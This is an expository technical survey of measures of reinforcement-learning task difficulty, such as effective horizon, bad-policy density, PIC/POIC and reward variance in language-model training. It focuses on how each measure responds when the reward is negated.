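For the lock, the sum is 10, because at each of the 10 steps an agent that has entered the code correctly so far loses 1 point by taking the wrong action. Everywhere else both actions earn 0, so there is no gap. Under the negated reward, the sum is 1. An agent can follow the code for nine steps and still avoid the penalty at the last one, so only the final action of the code has a gap.

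The sum changes in the right direction, but by far too little. A lock with 20 steps has a sum of 20, although finding its code takes about 524,000 tries on average. Conserva and Rauber point out that the sum does not explicitly capture how hard it is to reach the states where the gaps are, and that it can rise as a task gets easier. If three arms have averages of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89, the sum is 200, yet an agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best can pick any of them.

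One attempt to repair this is the gap-visitation complexity of Wagenmaker and colleagues, which Conserva and Rauber also survey. It combines the gaps with the probability of reaching each state. For actions that tie with the best, where the gap is 0, it uses the permitted error ε instead. The measure uses the reward, but working through the formula with ε = 0.1 gives the two locks values that differ by less than half a percent, with the negated lock slightly higher. Almost every state in either task has two tied actions, and the formula counts the visits needed to confirm the ties. It is closer to measuring the difficulty of proving that a policy is good than of finding one.

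### Bad-policy density

A more direct way to measure difficulty is to count how many policies are bad. Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, consider all the deterministic policies of a finite task, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state. For a chosen threshold τ (tau), they define

BPD(τ) = the fraction of deterministic policies whose expected return from the starting state is at most τ.

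For the lock, any threshold from 0 up to just below 1 gives a density of 1,023/1,024, or 0.999. For the negated lock, any threshold from −1 up to just below 0 gives 1/1,024, or 0.001.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold can be arbitrary. As a possible remedy, they suggest adding up the density over all thresholds from the lowest return of any policy to the highest, and leave the analysis of this total to future work. It has a simple form. A policy with return V counts as bad at every threshold from V up to the maximum, so it contributes max − V. Averaging over all policies gives

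integral of BPD(τ) = maximum return − mean return.

Negation reverses the sign of every return, so the integral becomes mean − minimum under the negated reward. The two integrals add up to the width of the range, and they are equal only if the mean is halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

The integral is 0.999 for the lock and 0.001 for its negation. For the cart, where the returns run from −1 to 5 with a mean of 1.5, the integral is 3.5 under R and 2.5 under −R. The 3.5 is the regret of a cart that behaves at random, because the integral is always the average regret of a policy picked at random from the list. If this regret is a fraction p of the range for a reward, it is a fraction 1 − p for the negation.

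This form also makes the integral easier to compute than the density. Abel and colleagues prove that finding the density at a given threshold is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sampling policies can approximate the density, but it works badly when the true density is close to 0 or 1. In a sample of 100 policies for the lock, there is a 91% chance that all of them fail, and the sample would then look the same as one from a lock with no code. The integral requires only the maximum, which standard planning methods find quickly, and the mean, which sampling estimates with a small error relative to the width of the range.

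Abel and colleagues also list a weakness that matters more here, which is that the density depends on how many policies are good but not on how well the reward guides a learner towards them. Suppose the lock clicks for each correct action until the first mistake, and each click earns 1 point. Only the full code earns all 10 points, so the density at any threshold from 9 to just below 10 is 1,023/1,024, as it is for the silent lock. The integral, as a share of the range, falls only from 0.999 to 0.90. But the clicking lock is very easy, because an agent can work out the code one action at a time.

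### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a measure that does take this guidance into account. They started from a simple learning algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, which has two settings, k and m. It works as follows:

1. At the first step, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that begin with those k actions and continue at random until the end.
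3. Average the returns for each sequence, find the sequence with the highest average, and fix its first action.
4. Move to the next step and repeat, starting every episode with the actions already fixed.

With horizon H and A actions, GORP tests A^k sequences at each of the H steps. Each test takes m episodes of H steps, so GORP uses H² × A^k × m steps of experience. This equals H² × A^(k + log m), with the logarithm to base A. The exponent k + log m takes the place of the full horizon in the worst-case bound, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues call it the effective horizon. More exactly, the effective horizon of a task is the smallest value of k + log m with which GORP returns an optimal policy at least half the time.

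Extra effort can go into either setting. A larger k means a more thorough search of the next few actions, while a larger m means a better estimate of what tends to happen after them.

Neither helps much on the lock, where the effective horizon is close to the true horizon of 10. With k = 10 and m = 1, GORP tries all 1,024 sequences and finds the code, which gives a value of 10 + log₂ 1 = 10. With k = 1, it compares the two possible first actions by continuing each at random. A run that begins with the right action has only a 1 in 512 chance of completing the code, so GORP needs hundreds of runs for each action before it is likely to see a difference. The definition requires success only half the time, so if GORP guesses whenever its averages tie, the best combination of settings gives a value a little under 9.

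On the negated lock, k = 1 and m = 1 always work. GORP may follow the code for the first nine steps, but at the last step it tries both actions and takes the one that doesn't lose a point. The effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 1 = 1, the lowest value possible. The formula gives 102,400 steps of experience for the lock with k = 10, and 200 for its negation.

The clicking lock also has an effective horizon of 1, because the right action always earns at least one point and the wrong action earns none. This doesn't change if the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode, since GORP adds up the points from the whole run. Under the negated reward, the agent should make a mistake immediately, and GORP finds this just as easily, so the effective horizon is still 1. The cart's effective horizon is also 1 under both R and −R. The measure is sign-sensitive, meaning that it can change when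 the reward is negated, but it doesn't change for either of these tasks.

The lock also illustrates a theorem from *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The theorem covers tasks in which every choice leads to a new branch of a tree and the only reward, given at the end, is either 0 or a fixed positive amount. The paper uses such tasks to model a language model writing out the solution to a mathematics problem. It proves that an agent can act optimally in them by always taking the action after which random behaviour would do best on average.

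Both locks satisfy the conditions if the negated reward is shifted up by 1, so that the code earns 0 and everything else earns 1. In the original lock, random behaviour after the first step succeeds with probability 1/512 if the first action matches the code and 0 if it doesn't. In the reversed lock, these probabilities are 511/512 and 1. The difference is 1/512 in both cases, and an agent would need about the same order of experience to detect it reliably in either task. The agent has to detect it in the original lock, but in the reversed lock it can choose wrongly at each of the first nine steps and still get the full reward.

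### How well it predicted real training

To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks with complete tables of their states, actions and rewards. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. The tasks have horizons from 10 to 200 steps, and some have tens of millions of states. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for five million steps. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

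In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by taking whichever action has the highest value under random behaviour. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared five bounds on the experience needed with the amount the algorithms used. The table below gives rank correlations over the tasks that each algorithm solved, and the last column shows how far off each bound typically was for PPO.

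| Bound based on | Uses the reward | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | yes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| Effective planning window | yes | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Covering length | no | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| States × actions × horizon | no | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Worst case | no | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |

The effective planning window is the number of steps of future reward an agent must consider to choose well. Unlike the effective horizon, it does not account for anything after those steps.

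The bounds that ignore the reward are much worse at ranking the tasks. The amount of experience DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77 with the amount PPO needed, so the effective horizon predicted PPO's performance about as well as DQN's did. The product of states, actions and horizon came closest in absolute terms but ranked the tasks poorly.

These results support using the reward in a measure of difficulty, but they are only indirect evidence about the effect of its sign. The 155 tasks differ in layout as well as reward, and no task is compared with its negation. A direct test would be to train PPO on BRIDGE with every reward negated and compare the actual change in difficulty with the change in the effective horizon. The three reward-free bounds would predict no change.

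The closest experiment to such a test changed only the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the learner, and measured how much each version changed the amount of experience PPO and DQN needed. The change predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the effective planning window had a higher correlation, 0.70. The three reward-free bounds had a correlation of 0 because they predict the same difficulty for every version of a task.

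The effective horizon was useful for predicting which versions would become easier or harder, but it tended to get the amount wrong. For PPO, its prediction was typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change was typically off by a factor of only 1.3. Shaping usually made little difference in these tasks, so the reward-free bounds, which predict no change, were often nearly right.

Shaping doesn't change the effective horizon if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. It then adds the same number to the return of every run from a given state, so GORP's comparisons stay the same. A neural network might still learn faster because rewards arrive earlier. The effective horizon can change only if the final potential differs between runs.

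### Chance and neural networks

GORP relies on a fixed series of actions leading to the same state every time, which isn't guaranteed when outcomes are random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace GORP's averages with a neural network that learns to predict the return of random behaviour from any state. Their algorithm, SQIRL, uses those predictions to look a few steps ahead. Like GORP, it explores by acting at random.

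They also give a definition of the effective horizon that doesn't refer to any algorithm. It is the smallest value, over k, of

k + log(1/Δ²),

again with the logarithm to base A. Here Δ is the smallest difference, in any state at any step, between the value of the best action and that of the next best, leaving out ties. The values come from looking k − 1 steps beyond the action and assuming random behaviour after that.

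On the lock, Δ is 1/2^(10 − k), so the formula gives k + 2(10 − k) = 20 − k. The smallest value is 10, at k = 10. On the negated lock with k = 1, Δ is 1/512 and the formula gives 19, because random behaviour has a small chance of entering the code. With k = 2, the agent sees that it can still leave the code at the next step, so all its earlier choices tie. Only the last step makes a difference, of 1 point, so Δ is 1 and the formula gives 2 + log₂ 1 = 2. The new definition therefore also separates the two locks, giving 10 and 2 where the original gave about 10 and 1.

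To test this version, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the 155 BRIDGE tasks by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. GORP solved only 26 of these tasks. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The amount of experience it needed correlated with PPO's at 0.83, while PPO's and DQN's correlated at only 0.48. This suggests that standard algorithms often succeed for the same reason as SQIRL, namely that random behaviour followed by a little lookahead is informative enough.

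More recent results are less encouraging for all these measures. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) built Pharos, a software library that can show an agent the same task either as an image or as a list of numbers. They trained DQN on many variants of four games, two with fewer than 100 states and two, versions of Freeway and Breakout, with millions. They tried to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon, the sum of reciprocal gaps and the diameter.

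A single linear model for all the games, which also included the game and the type of input, explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models for each type of input explained 60% with lists of numbers and 30% with images. DQN did worse with images on a simple grid but better with them in Freeway and Breakout. None of the three measures could have predicted these differences, because the underlying task, its reward and therefore its effective horizon were the same for both inputs.

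Models for individual games did better, explaining 42% to 96% of the variation, but the useful predictors changed from game to game. In Freeway, only the type of input was statistically significant. Conserva and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of making sense of the input often outweighs the difficulties that these measures describe. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026), a paper on robotic arms, likewise reports that there is still no unified measure of difficulty for tasks too large for a table.

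The Pharos results don't directly contradict BRIDGE. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked tasks by the experience needed to solve them completely, and included only solved tasks in their correlations. Conserva and colleagues predicted the amount of reward lost during a fixed training period, whether or not DQN ever solved the game. Still, a team should not expect a task's effective horizon to reliably predict how a neural network will perform, with either sign of the reward. The difference between 10 and 1 for the two locks comes from the tasks themselves, and a network's trouble with its input adds to the difficulty.

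### Shortest and longest paths

Negation can also change how hard a task is to compute, even when the agent has a complete map and nothing to learn. Suppose a driver wants to get from one junction to another without passing through any junction twice. The best route is the shortest one if the driver loses 1 point per street, and the longest one if the driver gains 1 point per street. On a square grid of nine junctions, the shortest route between opposite corners uses four streets, and the longest uses eight and visits every junction.

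Finding the shortest route is easy. A program marks the junctions one street away from the start, then those two streets away, and so on until it reaches the destination. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the map.

Finding the longest route is NP-hard. If a map has n junctions, a route that visits all of them uses n − 1 streets. A fast method for finding the longest route would therefore also determine whether such a route exists, which is itself an NP-hard problem. No method can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the map's size) unless P = NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the P vs NP question as unsolved in late November.

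The difference comes from the rule against repeating junctions. When streets subtract points, going in a circle only lowers the score, so the shortest route obeys the rule automatically. A program doesn't need to track where the driver has been and only has to consider each junction once. When streets add points, going in a circle would raise the score, so the program has to track which junctions the driver has already used. With 30 junctions, there can be nearly 8 billion combinations of the current junction and the set of junctions already visited.

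On a map of one-way streets where you can't drive in a circle, the rule doesn't affect either problem, so both are easy. A program can find the longest route by negating every street's length and running a suitable shortest-route method.

A worst-case label can hide the difference here too. If streets may have positive or negative lengths, reversing the signs turns every longest-route problem into a shortest-route problem, so the class of shortest-route problems is NP-hard. That label applies both to finding the quickest way home and to finding the longest possible detour, although the first is easy on any map.

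## Policy information capacity and its one-directional variant

Two measures from 2021 require only running policies and adding up the rewards. They can therefore be used for a robot whose joints can take any angle, which, unlike the tasks in BRIDGE, has no complete table of states. Policy information capacity (PIC) measures how strongly the choice of policy affects the return, and it is the same for a reward and its negation. Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) measures how strongly the choice of policy affects the chance of a near-optimal episode. Negating the reward can change POIC, but in some important cases it doesn't.

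### Random weight guessing

Both measures start from random weight guessing. A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine which action it takes in each situation. Random weight guessing draws these numbers at random, runs the untrained network for some episodes, records the returns, and repeats with new weights. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) used this method to study five standard control tasks, testing 10,000 networks of each of three small designs for 20 episodes per network.

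In one of these tasks, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. More than 3% of the simplest random networks solved the task without any training, which means they averaged above 195 points. If a fraction p of networks succeed, finding one takes 1/p guesses on average, or about 33 here. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms.

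MountainCar is much harder. A weak car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of a hill, for at most 200 steps, and an average of −110 counts as a solution. The best of the 30,000 networks averaged −120.2, and a large share of the networks never reached the top and scored −200. Under the negated reward, never reaching the top earns the maximum of 200 points, so a few guesses would find an optimal policy. The number of guesses needed to solve a task therefore changes when the reward is negated. But it also depends on a chosen threshold, and researchers can't estimate it when every guess fails.

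### Two formulas

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, use all the returns instead of counting successes. Their measures rely on entropy, which is the uncertainty about a random quantity. If R is the return of an episode and p(r) is the probability of the return r, then

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log p(r).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. PIC is the mutual information between the return and the policy's weights Θ:

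PIC = I(R; Θ) = H(R) − average over θ of H(R | Θ = θ).

The first term is the uncertainty about the return when the randomly chosen policy is unknown. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the policy's weights θ are known. PIC is high if different policies earn different returns and each policy earns about the same return every time. It is zero if the choice of policy doesn't affect the return.

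Furuta and colleagues treat a high PIC as a sign of an easy task, because an agent that can control its return should be able to raise it. They support this with a theorem about picking the better of two random policies by comparing their average returns over several episodes. If each policy's returns are normally distributed, the chance of picking the wrong one has an upper bound that shrinks as the true averages move apart and as each policy's returns become more predictable. A high PIC suggests that both conditions hold. The bound uses the square of the difference between the averages, so it is the same when the goal is to pick the worse policy.

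POIC replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O that marks near-optimal episodes. An episode with return r gets the mark with probability

P(O = 1) = e^((r − r_max)/η),

where r_max is the highest possible return and η (eta), the temperature, determines how strict the marking is. The best episodes always get the mark. An episode that falls 3 points short gets it 5% of the time when η = 1, and almost never when η is close to 0. Then

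POIC = I(O; Θ) = H(O) − average over θ of H(O | Θ = θ).

The procedure for estimating both is:

1. Draw N sets of weights at random.
2. Run each of the N policies for M episodes, without training, and record the returns.
3. For PIC, divide the range from the lowest to the highest return into B equal bins. Use the share of returns in each bin, over all policies and then for each policy separately, to calculate the two entropies.
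4. For POIC, average the marking probability over each policy's episodes and then over all policies, and calculate the entropies of O from these averages.
5. Choose the temperature that makes POIC as large as possible.

### Why PIC ignores the sign

Negating the reward changes only the return of each episode, from r to −r, so different returns remain different. The probability of −r is therefore the probability that r had before, both over all policies and for each policy separately. Entropy depends only on these probabilities, so both terms of PIC stay the same.

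Negating the returns does not change the mutual information, because relabelling either variable with a smooth, reversible function leaves it the same. The appendix of *Estimating Mutual Information* lists this rule as a well-known fact. Negation only reverses the order of the bins, so the estimate from step 3 doesn't change either, unless a return lies exactly on the border between two bins.

The proof also applies to any other change that keeps different returns different. For example, swapping the best return with a mediocre one leaves the true PIC unchanged. PIC measures how much control the policy has over the return, not which returns are good.

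Furuta and colleagues point out that POIC's exponential is "more likely to favor reward maximization rather than minimization", and consider this an advantage. The table illustrates the effect with four equally likely policies, each with a fixed return. It also includes the ten-step combination lock, with each of its 1,024 sequences as one policy.

| Returns | Share of policies that are optimal | PIC (bits) | POIC at low temperature (bits) |
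|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 10, 10 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0, −9, −10, −10 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lock | 1/1,024 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Negated lock | 1,023/1,024 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

In the first row, the returns 0, 9 and 10 have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing the policy removes all the uncertainty, so PIC is also 1.5 bits. The second row has the same probabilities, so it has the same PIC. At low temperature, POIC is 1 bit for the original reward, because half the policies get the mark, and 0.81 bits for the negation, because only a quarter do. POIC therefore correctly rates the original as easier, since a random guess finds an optimal policy half the time instead of a quarter.

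### Where POIC ignores it too

The next two rows show the limit of this repair. With returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1, one policy in four gets the mark, and after negation three in four do. A yes-or-no variable is equally uncertain whether it is "yes" a quarter or three-quarters of the time, so POIC is 0.81 bits for both rewards. The problem is more extreme for the locks, where POIC gives the negated lock, in which almost every policy is optimal, the same very low score as the original. A task in which every policy is perfect scores 0, the lowest possible value.

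This happens in every task with only two possible returns, pass and fail, even if a policy's results vary between episodes. At low temperature, the mark means "pass" under the reward and "fail" under its negation, and either one determines the other. POIC then equals PIC, and neither changes when the reward is negated.

A higher temperature could restore the difference. At η = 1, POIC is 0.29 bits for the returns 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.39 bits for their negation, which is the right order. But step 5 picks the temperature with the highest POIC, and in a pass-or-fail task that is always the lowest one. Raising the temperature only gives the mark to some failed episodes at random, which can't add information about the policy.

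A toy experiment by Furuta and colleagues is consistent with this. The agent moves through five states and earns 1 point for reaching a particular state, which takes one, two or three steps depending on the version. PIC was 0.087, 0.064 and 0.050 in the three versions, and POIC was 0.087, 0.062 and 0.049.

They also noticed a similar pattern while training networks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A small network got stuck at a mediocre solution and its POIC stayed high, while a larger network's POIC fell as its performance improved. They suggest that *minimizing* the reward might still have been easy from where the small network was stuck.

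### The test on 13 tasks

Furuta and colleagues tested whether the measures predict real difficulty on 13 standard control tasks. Five were the classic tasks that Oller and colleagues had studied. Five came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and involved walking or running robots such as Humanoid. The other three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, were running, reaching for a target and catching a ball in a cup. For each task, they drew 1,000 random policies from each of 56 combinations of network design and weight distribution, and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes.

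Their reference score for each task's true difficulty was the average return of 10 to 23 trained algorithms, counting different settings of an algorithm separately and including published results for the MuJoCo and DeepMind tasks. They rescaled this average so that 0 was the lowest return of any random policy and 1 was the highest return of any random policy or algorithm. CartPole was the easiest task at 0.97 and Humanoid the hardest at 0.47. A second reference score used the average return of the random policies instead.

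| Measure | Correlation with score from trained algorithms | Correlation with score from random policies |
|---|---|---|
| POIC | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| PIC | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of returns | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance of returns | 0.37 | 0.31 |

POIC's correlation of 0.807 with the first score is the only statistically significant result in the table. Three tasks had much higher POIC values than the rest, but the correlation was still 0.78 without them. PIC's correlation is negative, which would mean it tends to rate harder tasks as easier. But with only 13 tasks, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.31, so PIC may be unrelated to the score.

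Furuta and colleagues mention two possible reasons why POIC did better than the three measures below it in the table. One is that POIC takes the direction of the reward into account, while the other three are sign-blind and the reference score is about maximizing the reward. The other is that POIC needs only the probability of a yes-or-no variable, which is easier to estimate than a whole distribution of returns. Their experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

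The estimation problem could be serious for Furuta and colleagues, who had 1,000 episodes per policy and 100,000 bins. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, a guide for neuroscientists by Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), explains that calculating mutual information directly from observed frequencies gives too high a value when there are few observations for each possible value. In their simulation with 256 possible values, the error became negligible only with at least 32 observations per value.

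With 1,000 episodes, the estimated entropy of a policy's returns can't exceed the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.91). The estimate reaches this limit when every return falls into a different bin, however widely the true returns vary. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing up a pendulum and the returns are continuous, the average estimate was 6.81, so the resulting PIC of 3.71 is probably far too high. CartPole's returns are whole numbers up to 200, so the error there should be much smaller, and its PIC was only 1.23. Pendulum's higher PIC implies that it is much easier than CartPole, although the trained algorithms did better on CartPole. Errors that vary this much between tasks could make PIC's ranking of tasks wrong even if the sign of the reward were irrelevant.

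Researchers could separate the two explanations with little extra computation by negating the returns from the original experiment, recalculating POIC, and comparing the result with the same reference score. Both versions of POIC would use a yes-or-no variable and the same amount of data, differing only in direction. If the correlation stayed near 0.8, direction could not be the reason for POIC's success. A fuller test would also train the algorithms on the negated rewards to see whether POIC predicts which tasks become easier.

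### Choosing between rewards for the same task

In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta and colleagues also tested whether the measures could help designers choose a reward. They used two tasks, moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher) and steering a ball through a maze (Pointmaze), and wrote 16 rewards for each. All of them favoured getting closer to the goal, but some changed smoothly with distance and others only counted arrival. They trained PPO with each reward and correlated its normalized score with each measure. The correlations for PIC were 0.77 in Reacher and 0.69 in Pointmaze, and those for POIC were 0.55 and 0.73.

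PIC therefore did about as well as POIC when every reward pointed the same way. This is consistent with sign-sensitivity explaining POIC's advantage in the first test, because the rewards here did not differ in direction. But it also fits the other explanation, since comparing rewards within one task removes many of the differences that make estimation errors uneven.

In a footnote, Furuta and colleagues warn that their measures describe only how easy the given reward is to optimize. They advise designers to choose a reward that is easy to optimize while also "accurately reflecting the true task success". The Reacher test shows why designers need to check the second condition separately. The reward with the highest PIC, 0.841, subtracts points in proportion to the arm's straight-line distance from the target. If a programmer left out the minus sign, the PIC would still be 0.841, but training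 would teach the arm to stay as far from the target as it could.

The choice of random policies also affects how useful the measures are. Furuta and colleagues compared seven network designs on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. PIC's correlation with PPO's score was 0.78 when the weights were drawn from a normal distribution and −0.97 when they were drawn with Xavier uniform initialization, a common method that adjusts the range of the weights to the size of the network.

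### Robot arms with a known order of difficulty

A measure of difficulty is hard to check on tasks as different as CartPole and Humanoid, because nobody independently knows their true order of difficulty. Nkhumise and colleagues built a set of similar tasks whose order they could predict. In each task, a robot arm has to move its tip to a randomly placed target within 50 steps. The first arm has one link of 1 metre. The second has one link of 1.65 metres, so the same error in the joint's angle moves the tip further off course. The third has two links with a total length of 1.65 metres, so the agent must coordinate two joints.

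Each arm had a dense and a sparse version of the reward. The dense reward subtracts the squared distance to the target and a penalty for large actions at every step. The sparse reward is 0 at each step when the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. As expected, training with SAC, a widely used algorithm, was easiest on the short single link, hardest on the two-link arm, and easier with dense rewards than with sparse ones. With the sparse reward, SAC couldn't solve the two-link task without an additional technique.

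The researchers then ran 10,000 random policies on each task. Higher values are supposed to mean easier tasks.

| Arm | PIC, dense | POIC × 1,000, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 2.63 | 0.085 | 1.96 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.11 | 0.071 | 1.20 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.95 |

With dense rewards, PIC puts the three arms in exactly the wrong order. POIC correctly rates the two-link arm as hardest, but it rates the long single link as easier than the short one. It also rates the two-link task as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, which contradicts the training results. Among the sparse-reward tasks, both measures get the order right.

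Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random weight guessing causes the problem. Good policies may be so rare among random ones that the measures mostly reflect bad behaviour, and the random policies stay in the same region while a learning agent moves towards better ones. They propose, among other things, recalculating PIC and POIC around the agent's current policy at intervals during training and averaging the results.

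Estimation errors may also have contributed to PIC's failure. The sparse returns are whole numbers from −50 to 0, so they have at most 51 possible values, and 500 episodes per policy are enough for a reasonable estimate. The dense returns can take any value, and the researchers again used 100,000 bins. PIC's order was right for the sparse returns, where estimation was easy, but wrong for the dense ones, where it was hard. The differences in the table held up under repeated resampling, but resampling doesn't remove an error that affects every sample in the same way.

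This can't explain POIC's mistakes, because POIC doesn't use bins. Its largest mistake was on an additional task, in which the researchers put an obstacle in the two-link arm's way. Hitting the obstacle subtracted 1,000 points and ended the episode. SAC took longer to learn this task than the version without an obstacle, and PIC correctly ranked it as the hardest of the dense tasks. POIC was 0.0213, about 29 times as high as without the obstacle, which ranked this task as the easiest of all. This is probably because the random policies' returns fell into two separate bands, depending on whether the arm hit the obstacle. If the temperature was chosen to maximize POIC, as in the original procedure, most episodes without a collision may have received the mark. POIC would then have measured how much the policy affects the chance of a collision, and hardly at all whether the arm could reach the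 target.

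## Reward variance and pass rate in training language models

PIC and POIC describe random, untrained policies. A language model has already learned from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so its answers are far from random. The speed of training depends on how much the reward varies across the answers the model tends to give. The usual measure is the variance of the reward, which is the same for a reward and its negation.

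### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the token's logit. In reinforcement learning the model is the policy, and a complete answer usually counts as one action with one reward.

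Policy gradient methods estimate how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the average reward, and move the weights in the direction that raises it fastest. In practice, the training program samples answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

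Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular version that takes the average from a group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses groups of 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Negating the reward changes these advantages to −1.73 and 0.58.

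GRPO only compares answers within a group, so if all 16 answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is 0. The group then has no effect on the model, whether all the answers are right or all are wrong.

### Low variance makes training slow

A group with nearly equal rewards is almost as uninformative. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its reward, raised to the power 2/3. The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had almost no variation in reward even though the average was poor, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the reward on those prompts. Training on example answers first helped,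 and for some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. Let V be the variance of the reward over the starting model's answers, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward on a given prompt has risen by a chosen amount γ is then at least

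C / V^(1/3).

The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, a softmax policy, and training in very small steps with exact gradients. The constant C depends on the maximum answer length, how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights, the strength of an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model, and γ. If C stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

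The theorem limits how fast any reward can rise, including rewards not used in training. It therefore applies to the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and also to its negation. If the training reward has low variance, the true reward can't rise or fall quickly, so both the benefit of a right training reward and the damage from a wrong one are delayed.

People usually judge a reward model, a second model that scores answers, by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy doesn't determine how fast training raises the true reward, at least for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow by giving all the likely answers correctly ordered but almost equal scores. Another reward model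 can score one excellent answer far above the rest and get every pair among the rest wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, yet the true reward would rise reasonably fast if the starting model had a fair chance of giving the excellent answer.

### Accurate reward models that taught worse

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to represent people's true preferences. They trained five new reward models on ArmoRM's rankings of different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but had smaller differences between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

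The table shows four of these reward models and the true reward. The last column, added here, gives the accuracy after negation, ignoring ties.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy if negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.340 |
| Trained on half Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.360 |
| Trained on none of Pythia's answers | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.413 |
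| Compressed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. The compressed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but the language model improved much more slowly when trained on it than when trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but this advantage didn't last, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

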